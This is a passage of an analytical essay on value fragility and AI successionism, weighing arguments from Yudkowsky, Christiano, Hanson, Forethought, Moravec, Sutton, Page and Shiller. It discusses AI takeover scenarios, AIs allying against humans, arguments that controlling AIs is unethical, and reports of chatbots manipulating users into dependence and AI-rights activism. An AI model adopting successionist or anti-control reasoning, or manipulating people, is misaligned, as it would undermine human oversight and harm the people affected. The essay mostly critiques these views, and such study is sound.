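Soares answers that an AI could care about people in the wrong way. It might grant people's wishes, so that only those most careful about what they wish for survive. It is unclear whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. An AI might also use the few resources it set aside for such care on creatures it likes better than actual humans. Christiano replies that someone who tried to help a weaker species, and found that it hated the help, would normally try something else. The exchange changed Soares's view slightly, and he came to think there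 was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with more or less random values would keep existing people around and change them to suit itself.

Even a willing AI might find it hard to learn what we want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that if AI becomes far more intelligent than we are, we will struggle to give it sensible instructions. Still, people who wanted to help ants could avoid pouring concrete on their nests. Keeping people alive takes much less understanding than designing their ideal world, and Christiano's claim requires only that AI keep people alive. Even so, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

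How much this slight care is worth depends on the moral view. Suppose an AI takes over and leaves humans ten billion stars, a trillionth of the 10²² that Moorhouse and MacAskill think a civilization from Earth could reach. On a linear view, if the AI does nothing valuable with the rest, this future has at most a trillionth of the value of the best feasible one. A total utilitarian would barely distinguish it from extinction. But on the bounded view that scores x common-sense utopias as x/(1 + x), ten billion of them are worth almost 1, and even one is worth 0.5. A 50% chance of such an AI is worth about 0.5 on the bounded view and at most half a trillionth on the linear one.

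The bounded figure assumes that the AI's own projects involve no significant suffering. If they do, a population of happy people around one star might do very little to make up for it. Otherwise, an AI that cared only slightly about people alive today could give them nearly everything they want for themselves, though on a linear view the future would still be almost a total loss.

### Aliens and octopuses

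Yudkowsky's 2009 claim covers every future without detailed inheritance from human morals, so it applies to futures run by aliens or by the intelligent descendants of octopuses. One commenter on his essay doubts that these would be worthless. He values an octopus's life much less than a human's but more than a paperclip. He expects natural selection to keep producing animals that feel pleasure and pain, and he doesn't think what such animals would want after reflection is random. Anyone who disagrees has to decide how far back in our ancestry value extends, and whether it extends to chimpanzees or *Homo erectus*. He adds that if octopuses aren't as worthless as paperclips, some kinds of AI might not be either.

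Another commenter imagines a switch that decides what happens after humans die out. In one position, no civilization ever arises again. In the other, octopuses develop one, with art, music and science. He would pay something to choose the octopuses. A third commenter thinks the octopus civilization would have no value because no humans would be there to value it.

The second commenter replies with a series of human futures. In one, humanity evolves over millions of years but keeps something like its present values. In another, people move into computers, and in another they later return to physical bodies built from newly invented genetic material. If he would care about the people at the end of that series, then what matters to him must be that they resemble us in how they feel and what they value, rather than that they descend from us biologically. The octopuses might resemble us just as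 much. The third commenter accepts that resemblance matters but thinks the move into computers would already lose a lot of value.

Even if the octopuses shared none of our values, their lives could still go well, so a hedonist should usually prefer a happy octopus civilization to an empty universe.

Soares guesses that a future run by a randomly chosen alien species would be much better than an empty universe, but far worse than what humans could achieve with the help of aligned superintelligence. He expects value to drop greatly at each step from humans with that help, to humans without it, to aliens, to a misaligned AI. He ranks aliens above the AI because a process like the one that shaped our values also shaped theirs. He puts the odds at two or three to one against many advanced alien species being conscious, though he thinks people might value even unconscious aliens with a fascinating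 history. Some overlap with human values could also make things worse, since a sadist has to care about other people's feelings to enjoy hurting them.

If he is right, the value of the future falls steeply but gradually as an AI's values move away from human ones. Suppose a hundred small steps lead from human values to those of a particular AI, and each step preserves 90% of the value. After seven steps, 48% is left, and after a hundred, less than 0.003%. The octopus case therefore counts strongly against the claim that only human inheritance can produce anything of worth, but it doesn't show that most minds would produce much.

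The AIs that people will build are also hard to place on this slope. Unlike aliens, they learn from human writing, but they have no evolutionary history of hunger, pain or raising children. Soares thinks the lack of that history matters more. Christiano's point about training is a reason to doubt that, and nobody has a good way to compare the two.

### Hanson's objection

Human values also change over time. The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated AI with Yudkowsky for years, raises this as an objection to the fear of AI. In Carlsmith's summary, Yudkowsky says we can't trust AIs with the future because their values would be too different from ours, and Hanson asks whether the same is true of the humans who will live in the future by default. A Roman senator would probably dislike much of modern morality, and people a million years from now may differ from us much more than we differ from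 him.

Yudkowsky can reply that our descendants will inherit our ways of criticizing our morals, so some of the change would be improvement. But some of it would come from fashion or competition, and we might not endorse the result. Hanson's objection shows that keeping humans in charge won't preserve our values. To show that AI control would be equally bad, he would also need to show that AI values would be as close to ours as our descendants' values.

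*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) suggests worrying less about what robots want and more about whether they obey the law. When Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak, stupid ones that would remain beneath them. He compares this to choosing a country to live in. Most people would want cheap goods, friends nearby and protection from thieves. Few would look for a country of short, sickly people, or choose one by how its residents answered a survey about values.

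Hanson thinks the same goes for robots. While their abilities are similar to ours, we should want them to be capable and peaceful so that we can trade with them. Their tastes would matter a little, because they could crowd our hiking trails or, if they liked the same food as us, make it easier to find. Once they become vastly more capable than us, humans would be like retirees abroad, who have few skills to sell but can live comfortably on their savings as long as the locals respect their property.

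One commenter on the post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. Hanson's answer has to be that the law would stop them from using our property, and that the robots would uphold this law because they need it among themselves. But a powerful group can respect its own members' property while taking property from outsiders. European colonists had courts, contracts and land titles, and still took an enormous amount of land from the people already living there. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's similar fear that AIs would make peace with one another and leave out humans, who would have almost nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves.

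A commenter on Carlsmith's essay takes a position closer to Hanson's. He argues that if adding powerful people who don't share your values were bad for you, ordinary population growth would be too, because it reduces your share of the world's power. Yet he doubts he would be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. He makes an exception for AIs that are warlike, isolated from our culture, or inclined to unite against humans. These exceptions matter a lot because a shared legal system might fail to restrain such AIs.

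Even if the law held, it would protect what humans own without determining what robots do with everything else. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement may not mind if robots fill distant galaxies with paperclips, but a total utilitarian would object strongly. Hanson is therefore more convincing about how people could live safely among AIs than about whether an AI civilization would be good.

### Other people's ideal futures

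If small differences in values matter so much between humans and AIs, they might also matter between you and your neighbor. In his 2024 essay "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith points out that the argument from extremal Goodhart puts no limit on how small a difference can be and still matter. The argument also doesn't depend on one of the agents being a machine.

He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Any of the lines will take you from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but further on one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. At the extremes, Alexander jokes, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believers would sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

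Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with the futures that Yudkowsky uses as examples of lost value, such as an endless replay of the best experience. If they still felt that way after long reflection, Yudkowsky would value their ideal future about as little as a paperclip maximizer's.

Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of why AIs would go wrong seems to apply to people as well. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to have messy minds that resolve their inner conflicts in ways that depend on accidental details. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but doesn't correct its goals in the same way. Human minds are also messy, and reality doesn't correct our goals either.

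Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that you shouldn't trust even your own future self. Reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly, and your new ideal future might then be worthless by your old standards. The only person who could safely rule the universe would be you as you are now. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this, and Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he thinks Yudkowsky's premises lead toward this conclusion unless we weaken them or add something.

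Carlsmith considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to claim that human values converge on reflection, which he calls a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Another is to claim that people's selfish desires are easy to satisfy, so their impartial values will decide what happens to the galaxies. But if such desires make humans safe, developers could try to give AIs desires that are easy to satisfy too.

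He is more attracted to the idea that the trouble comes from imagining any single agent with unlimited power. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because laws, rivals and divided power keep any one of them from gaining that much control. On this view, AI looks less like a unique problem of values and more like a problem of power, although it may also upset the balance that has protected us so far. A balance of power also isn't enough unless someone with good values holds some of that power.

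A defender of the original argument could instead accept that other people's ideal futures are poor by her standards and say that an AI's is worse. Suppose she rates a typical human's ideal future at 0.01 and an unaligned AI's at 0.00001. Human control is then a thousand times better, though she loses at least 99% of the possible value either way. This position is consistent, but the general argument for fragility doesn't establish how far apart the two numbers are, so she needs separate evidence about how much closer humans' values are to one another than to those of the AIs people will build.

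### If there are moral truths

If moral realism is true, superintelligences might come to agree about ethics, just as physicists on different planets would presumably agree about the mass of an electron. An AI that began with strange goals might then end up doing what is good, but it would have to both discover the moral truths and be motivated to act on them.

If there are moral truths, an AI might well find them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that our greatest philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, only just able to do philosophy. A mind better suited to philosophy might settle questions we have failed to answer for thousands of years. This assumes that careful reasoning is enough. If understanding that pain is bad requires having felt pain, an AI without feelings might never grasp it.

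Whether an AI would be motivated by its moral beliefs depends on whether internalism or externalism is true. Internalists think that believing something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. Externalists think a person could sincerely hold the belief and not care. If externalism is true, an AI could understand ethics perfectly and still go on making paperclips. If internalism is true, it could not form a moral belief without being motivated by it, but it might avoid forming one. A paperclip maximizer would have a good reason not to study moral philosophy if it expected this to reduce its interest in paperclips. It might still form moral beliefs unexpectedly, but the resulting motivation could be too weak to change what it does.

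Forethought raises the same problem for humans. Many people believe they should give more to charity but don't, and others would rather not hear the argument for giving more. The correct moral view might also strike most people as bizarre or even alien, and they would then not be eager to follow it even if they knew it. So realism makes agreement about ethics more likely, but it may also widen the gap between what is right and what anyone wants to do.

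Moral realism also strengthens the charge that judging the future by human values is parochial. If there are moral truths independent of human reflection, human values may be badly mistaken, and an AI that discovered and followed those truths could create a better future than people ever would. The charge is weaker if value depends on human reflection, because humans then can't be completely wrong about it in the long run.

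Meta-ethical hedonism gives a more definite reason to expect convergence. It holds that goodness is a property of certain experiences, and that having such an experience makes a being more likely to believe that it is good. Humans, aliens and conscious AIs might then all be drawn toward the same values, though an AI that felt nothing would not be drawn toward them in this way. Forethought sees some merit in this theory but isn't confident in it. Even if it is true, the best experiences may be possible only for minds very different from the ones making the decisions. For example, a bat can't find out what it is like to be human and remain a bat, so it has no selfish reason to create human pleasures.

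### If there are no moral truths

If there are no independent moral truths, "the right values" might mean whatever a person would want after reflecting in the way she thinks best. People already agree about a lot, such as the importance of health and freedom, but Forethought thinks this is only weak evidence that reflection would lead them to the same values, because much of the agreement is about means. A hedonist and a desire theorist both want cures for disease, but once nobody is ill, one may want to create uniform bliss and the other a world of people with rich and varied desires.

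People have also done very little reflecting so far, and small differences between their values may grow as they do more, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close together after ten meters but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Advanced technology would let people change their values much more by altering their own minds, and different people might choose different AI advisers to guide them.

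Past moral progress offers little reassurance. We approve of modern values partly because we grew up with them, so history's movement toward them is weak evidence that it will keep moving toward the truth. Much of the progress also came from victims who could organize and protest. Chickens can't, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Future digital workers might not protest either if their makers design them to enjoy serving.

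Forethought also doubts that good advice from superintelligent AIs would be enough. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether to change those aims. Wealth might help, since people who already have everything they want can afford to be generous, but billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion might earn. A rich person can also always find more to want, such as a thousand extra years of bliss or more galaxies than her rival.

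Two people who both become classical utilitarians may still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought argues that shared human nature is far too vague to lead everyone to the same answers when there are astronomically many to choose from. It concludes that we should take two other possibilities more seriously than the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with AIs. One is that almost nobody converges, and the other is that something about the world leads many humans, aliens and AIs to the same values.

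People usually use value fragility to argue for human control of the future, but that argument faces a serious challenge because it depends on which minds would converge on the same values. If almost nobody converges, most humans would also create futures that are nearly worthless to you. If many kinds of mind converge, an AI might come to share your values without inheriting them from humans. The argument is strongest if most humans would converge but AIs would not, which is the case Forethought finds least plausible.

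However, the challenge depends on how much agreement a good future needs. Shared human nature may not lead everyone to choose exactly the same kind of bliss, but it may still lead them all to reject paperclips. On an easygoing moral view, that could be enough. Forethought's reasoning is strongest on fussy views, where even a decent civilization falls far below the best feasible future.

### Trade between different values

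People who disagree about values can still reach a good outcome by bargaining. As in Greenblatt's example of altruists and status seekers, a small group of total utilitarians could buy the distant galaxies from a majority that cares little about them. If the majority wanted only a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, both groups would get almost everything they want. Forethought thinks this kind of trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future, and that superintelligent AIs could help by finding such bargains and making unbreakable contracts.

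Trade works less well when both sides want as many resources as possible. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have nothing to exchange, so if they start with half the universe each, they end with half. A group that wants bliss and a group that wants wisdom might do better by creating beings with a lot of both. Each group could then get, for example, 80% of the best possible result on its view, instead of 50%. But Forethought expects the best use of resources on any linear view to be very specific, which makes such overlaps unlikely.

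If the correct view is linear, much therefore depends on how much its supporters own at the start. Forethought makes a rough guess that people with altruistic aims will be about ten times as common among those whose desires grow in proportion to resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up only 1% of that group, and some of them may have the wrong altruistic aims.

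Humans can trade with AIs only if they own something the AIs want and can't take. Hanson's shared law would protect that ownership, but a violent takeover would end it. Humans would then depend on the slight kindness that Christiano hopes for.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless he gives her his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world becomes much worse by his standards. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used to do good. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody carries one out.

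Forethought finds that if even a small but significant share of resources went to carrying out threats, a mostly-great future would be unlikely on most views. The main exception is the easygoing view that limits value and counts goods and bads jointly, provided bads don't weigh much more than goods. If people could prevent such threats, linear views would be the only ones on which a mostly-great future would still be hard to reach through trade. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth, and researchers are reluctant to publish on them because their work might give people ideas for making threats.

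Trade also depends on many people having power. If only a few do, the right values may not be represented among them. A majority vote could also ban whatever a minority cares about most. MacAskill once thought a surviving humanity would achieve less than 1% of the best feasible value. Arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer study of them then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

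Forethought offers a calculation against seeking as much power as you can because you doubt that others will ever share your values. Suppose nobody comes to share the same values, you have a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would if you had all the power. If you spend your life increasing your power a hundredfold, you gain about a millionth of the possible value. Now suppose that many kinds of mind come to share the same values, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that the future would then achieve 10% of its potential. You could gain as much by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, and Forethought thinks a dedicated person can raise it by more.

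The calculation treats the best possible future as equally important whether or not many minds converge. That is debatable, because if nobody converges, "best" means only best by your own standards. MacAskill thinks he would probably care less about distant galaxies in that case, which gives him another reason to focus on the possibility that many minds converge. But if they do, it matters least whether humans are in charge, provided that the AIs have the time and motivation to work out what is good.

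## The arguments that it would be good for AI to replace humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Few successionists would welcome AIs that filled the galaxy with paperclips. Most expect AIs to be wiser, happier or more capable than people, but value fragility is a reason to doubt this.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might happen one day and even be desirable, but then rely on the bold claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Value fragility is compatible with the modest claim but conflicts with the bold one.

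Successionists argue that AIs are humanity's children, that succession is the next step of evolution, that preferring humans is a prejudice, and that artificial beings could live better lives than people do. The same person often makes several of these arguments, but the arguments rest on different premises and need different answers.

### Who holds the view now

In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel (2026) reports in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* that attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Faggella suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humans may not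 be the best beings to carry it forward. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Samuel concludes that this is no longer a fringe view. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Carson attended too. Faggella's remark implies that most Americans would side with Carson.

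The effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement has spread similar ideas since 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible and writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate." The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he isn't necessarily a successionist, since he claims in his own manifesto that people will always be the masters of technology.

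Other people expect AI to take over but don't welcome it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, guesses that it will but adds "I hope I'm wrong", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (2026, *Handing over humanity*) that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence, though he preferred a different outcome.

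Some people also want to become the successors themselves. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that the term distracts from a larger group who want "posthumans" to take over from our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of people. The investor Peter Thiel seems close to this position. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) recounts that when an interviewer asked Thiel in 2025 whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes. Thiel then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

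In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that people and AIs will merge by default. He compares merging to implanting swords in people's arms, which surgeons could do but nobody wants. He also says that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. If he is right, people who hope to become humanity's successors by merging with AI may be replaced instead.

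It can be hard to tell which of these views someone holds. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans (Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*), but he didn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterward.

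Polls about AI risk don't show how many people would welcome an AI successor. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted a pause in development. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity could welcome that outcome, though presumably few of those who wanted a pause would.

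### AIs as humanity's children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known version of this argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He predicted that robots would take over from humans and thought people should be glad of it. In 1995 he told *Wired* that people could build "new children who are properly suited for the new conditions". He later wrote that he was less alarmed than many others because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form."

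His argument has three premises.

1. Intelligent machines will grow out of human culture, learn our skills, and share our goals and values.
2. Machines like that are our children in every way that matters.
3. Parents should be glad if their children inherit the world and surpass them.

Value fragility contradicts the last part of premise 1. Moravec states the assumption explicitly in his later book *Robot*, in a passage quoted in the AbeBooks description. He says we can view the machines as children of our minds because they will "share our goals and values." He may be right that we should be proud of machines that share our values, but if the machines' values differ slightly from ours and value is fragile, they might fill the universe with things we would find worthless.

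In his essay on the moral value of unaligned AI, Paul Christiano suggests that people are optimistic about AI successors because they compare them with children, and that comparing them with corporations would be just as accurate. Optimists imagine artificial children spreading through the universe and making some strange new kind of art, but Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the spreading, in pursuit of some strange new kind of profit.

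A corporation fits much of Moravec's description. People create it, it takes over their skills, and it can outlive them. Its founders may love their families and care about their neighbors, but none of this appears in the accounts it uses to make decisions. Hardly anyone would be proud to leave the universe to it. Corporations today are also safer than an automated one would be, because they employ people who can refuse to do something terrible.

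The comparison has limits too, because language models learn from human writing, which reflects much more of what people care about than a balance sheet does. But children don't get their values only from what they read and hear. A newborn can already feel pain, and will soon feel affection and boredom, without anyone designing these capacities. We can't predict from either comparison how AIs will turn out, but Christiano's shows that people can create something without passing on their values.

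Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, uses the comparison with children to argue against controlling AIs. In an interview quoted by Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but they also have some idea of what their child will want as an adult. Elon Musk's version of the comparison is instead a reason to work on alignment. According to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, he told a court in 2026 that parents can't control a very smart child who has grown up, but can try to instill honesty, integrity and concern for humanity.

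Even if AIs were our children, it wouldn't follow that they should replace us. Children normally inherit the house after their parents die, and they share it with their brothers and sisters. Kulveit points out that most people want their own human children to inherit the future.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher makes a more limited argument. He thinks that creating artificial offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because it matters to us that human-like lives continue after we die. This is a reason to create such beings, but it doesn't require replacing humanity, because human children can live alongside them. The argument also applies only if the offspring live human-like lives, which value fragility gives us reason to doubt.

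### Succession as the next step of evolution

When Sutton released a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023, he wrote that people should prepare for the inevitable succession from humanity to AI but not fear it. In the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should therefore embrace it with courage and pride.

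He explained why he thinks it is inevitable in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organization can decide for the whole world how things should go. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, and they won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power, so power will pass to AIs or to people enhanced by AI.

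These steps support a prediction, and each is open to dispute. For instance, the most intelligent people don't usually run countries, though the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be much greater than the gap between two people. But even if the prediction is correct, we can't conclude that succession would be good unless we also assume that whatever wins the competition for power will use it well. People who think value is fragile reject that assumption.

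Natural selection favors whatever leaves more copies of itself, whether or not the result has any value. Tapeworms descend from animals with guts, but they lost their own because they could absorb food from their hosts. Some cave fish lost their eyes. Carlsmith's "locusts", which burn galaxies to spread faster, would also succeed by this measure. Consciousness could disappear as the eyes of cave fish did, if minds without it need fewer resources to run.

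Verdon appeals to physics rather than biology. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he writes that the universe favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (roughly, energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy, and that e/acc aims to help this happen. But a forest fire also turns free energy into entropy. Few people would think a swarm of machines that only burned fuel and copied themselves was better than a civilization that also made music, even though the swarm might produce entropy faster.

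A successionist might reply that evolution has gone well so far. It began with bacteria and eventually produced creatures that fall in love and study the stars, so we have no reason to expect the next step to be worse. This is some evidence, but weaker than it seems. Only creatures that can think about value can ask how well evolution has gone, so they will always find that their own history produced such creatures. Also, our ancestors all had bodies to feed and protect, and a mind designed by engineers would not have to develop under the same pressures.

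Inevitability doesn't make succession good either. We will all die eventually, but we still have good reason to look before crossing the road. Even if AI will take over one day, it matters a great deal which AI does so and when. Sutton accepts that some versions of succession would be better than others, so he could agree that people should try to bring about the better ones. He opposes doing this through centralized control based on fear, and prefers decentralized cooperation.

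The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also objects to controlling powerful AIs, arguing that it would be unethical to treat them as slaves. If AIs turn out to be moral patients, this is a serious objection to forcing them to work. But it is a reason to give them rights, or not to create them until we know how to treat them well, rather than a reason to let them replace humanity. The abolition of slavery gave freed people a claim to equal rights and did not require anyone else to die out.

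### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight just because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term in the 1970s by comparing people's treatment of animals to racism and sexism. Some successionists think preferring humans to AIs is equally arbitrary.

People usually attribute this argument to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, but they know about it mainly from Elon Musk, who opposes it. Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk claimed that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, and that Page called him a speciesist for objecting. Musk had a reason to make Page sound alarming, because he was telling the jury that this argument led him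 to help start OpenAI.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page and Musk argue at a party, gives a milder account in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He confirms that Page accused Musk of speciesism. But he says Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. On this account, Page was making a prediction as well as a moral claim. Tegmark is a better witness than Musk, but his report is still secondhand.

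The argument depends on both a moral claim and a prediction, and value fragility contradicts only the prediction. The moral claim is that a being's interests don't count for less because it belongs to another species or is made of silicon. The prediction is that AIs will have interests at least as important as ours, and that their future will go well by a standard that doesn't favor any species. If both are true, it is hard to see why the future should be human.

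A person can reject speciesism and still expect an AI civilization to be worthless. Suppose someone tells you about two planets without mentioning what their inhabitants look like or are made of. On one, the inhabitants fall in love, tell jokes and argue about philosophy. On the other, nobody feels anything and machines make paperclips. If you prefer the first planet, you can't be favoring your own species, because you don't know which species lives there. You would presumably still prefer it if you learned that its inhabitants were robots.

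Alexander's essay supports this way of seeing the dispute. He first thought Page and Musk had irreconcilable values, but then realized he might agree with either, depending on the facts. In his optimistic story, AIs have recognizable hopes and dreams, live peacefully with humans for a while, and then settle the galaxy, where they make art we couldn't understand. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip maximizer kills everyone and erases all records of human history because their atoms are useful. He expects something between the two by default, and thinks the kinds of AI he would be comfortable leaving the future to won't appear unless people work to create them.

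It is fair to call someone speciesist if they would oppose even the optimistic story just because the robots weren't human. But if billions of people want to go on living, an impartial person has to give those desires as much weight as similar desires in AIs. Someone who thought it would be fine for AIs to kill everyone, so long as the AIs survived, would be ignoring human interests altogether.

### Better lives for artificial beings

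The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the most careful argument for successionism. Shiller concludes that once people can design artificial creatures that would have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to these creatures.

Shiller rules out force and does not call for anyone to commit suicide. He imagines people having artificial offspring instead of biological ones, or each human generation being much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. He doesn't claim that everyone has a duty to take part. People may have a right to have natural children, and he argues only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do as a species.

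The argument has four premises.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to avoid giving these minds human vices such as cruelty, callousness and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Artificial creatures could get more wellbeing out of the same land, energy and materials.
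4. If we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.

Shiller calls premise 4 the Future Beneficence Principle. He supports it by comparing it with a principle most people already accept, that we should not make ourselves slightly better off when this would be far worse for future generations. Suppose a country adopts a policy of burning a lot of coal, and later generations suffer from a hotter climate. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist than would have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller argues that it must be wrong because it leads to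 a future with less wellbeing than another policy would, and that we have the same reason to choose a future with more wellbeing.

Someone could object that we have strong reasons not to make the future worse but only weak reasons to make it better. Shiller answers that almost every policy with large effects on the distant future does some harm as well as good. If we weighed harms heavily and gave benefits almost no weight, we might have to reject nearly all such policies, including very good ones. This reply is plausible against anyone who gives benefits no weight, but a person could still weigh harms somewhat more heavily than benefits.

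Value fragility is a reason to doubt that people will be able to satisfy the condition in Shiller's conclusion, but not a reason to reject premise 4. His second premise is about leaving out bad traits, whereas Yudkowsky's three minds go wrong because they lack something good. A mind could be gentle, rational and content and still replay one happy moment forever. To prevent this, designers would have to know which features of a mind matter and how to build them in reliably. Shiller assumes this ability in his first premise.

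One objection to Shiller's argument is that imperfection makes human lives better by giving us obstacles to overcome. Shiller agrees that obstacles can be valuable but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right ones. He argues that designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of imperfection by choosing how long they live and how often they fail at love. This assumes that designers would know the right amount. People have disagreed for thousands of years about how much hardship is good for a person, and a designer's mistake could affect every member of the new species.

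Shiller also says that the benefits would be greatest if they lasted for all later generations. For that to happen, the artificial creatures would have to live good lives and also make good decisions about their successors. A first generation might be perfectly happy yet want to create a second generation whose lives were empty.

We can see the effect on his argument by giving the outcomes rough values. Suppose a future with humans is worth 1, a future with well-designed successors 10, and one with badly designed successors 0. Replacement then has a higher expected value if its chance of success is above 10%. Someone who thinks that value is very fragile might put the chance at 1%, which makes replacement worth only 0.1. An optimist might put it at 50%, which makes it worth 5. But even the optimist should usually wait, because people can't undo replacement and more research could improve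 its chance of success. If another century of research would raise the chance from 50% to 95%, waiting would increase the expected value from 5 to 9.5, minus any value lost through the delay.

Premise 3 faces a different problem. If civilization spreads beyond Earth, humans could keep the whole planet and take almost nothing from anyone else, since the Sun is only one of about 10²² stars within reach. This holds even if a farm that feeds a thousand people could power far more digital minds. Shiller himself allows that people could keep a small number of humans for the sake of diversity. His argument therefore supports, at most, creating a great many happy artificial beings, and it gives hardly any reason for humanity to disappear.

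He considers whether people could instead improve themselves through medicine and genetics, but replies that human bodies are hard to repair and that designing new minds will probably be easier than removing our flaws. That may be true of aging and disease. But human minds already have the capacities that make our lives worth living, so someone who tries to improve them starts with most of what matters and can stop if a change goes wrong. If value is fragile, this is an important advantage over designing minds from scratch.

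### Objections that do not depend on fragility

Even if the successors would have wonderful lives, it could still be wrong to replace humanity, most obviously if this involved killing people. Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is far better than ours. He thinks even Page would want humans to defend themselves, and that this wouldn't be speciesist, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than how advanced the attackers are.

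Alexander adds that aliens who planned to kill us would not be as superior as they thought. This suspicion is reasonable but not conclusive, since the colonists also had art and science. The objection from rights is stronger because it applies however impressive the aliens are. A strict total utilitarian would reject it, since even eight billion deaths could be a small loss compared with galaxies full of happy lives. For most other people, the objection is enough to rule out any violent replacement.

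It doesn't rule out Shiller's peaceful version. If couples had one child on average, each generation would be about half the size of the last. Eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, without anyone dying early.

But this could happen voluntarily only if practically everyone agreed. If a million people kept having children and their numbers grew by 1% a year, there would be eight billion of them in about 900 years. So a replacement that respected everyone's choices would probably leave many humans alive. To eliminate humanity, someone would have to stop the remaining people from having children, which Shiller does not propose.

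Kulveit thinks that in practice successionists would have to use force or trickery, because most people don't want to be replaced. Consent would also mean little if AIs had manipulated people into giving it. He notes that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded people to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights, and he expects later systems to be much more persuasive.

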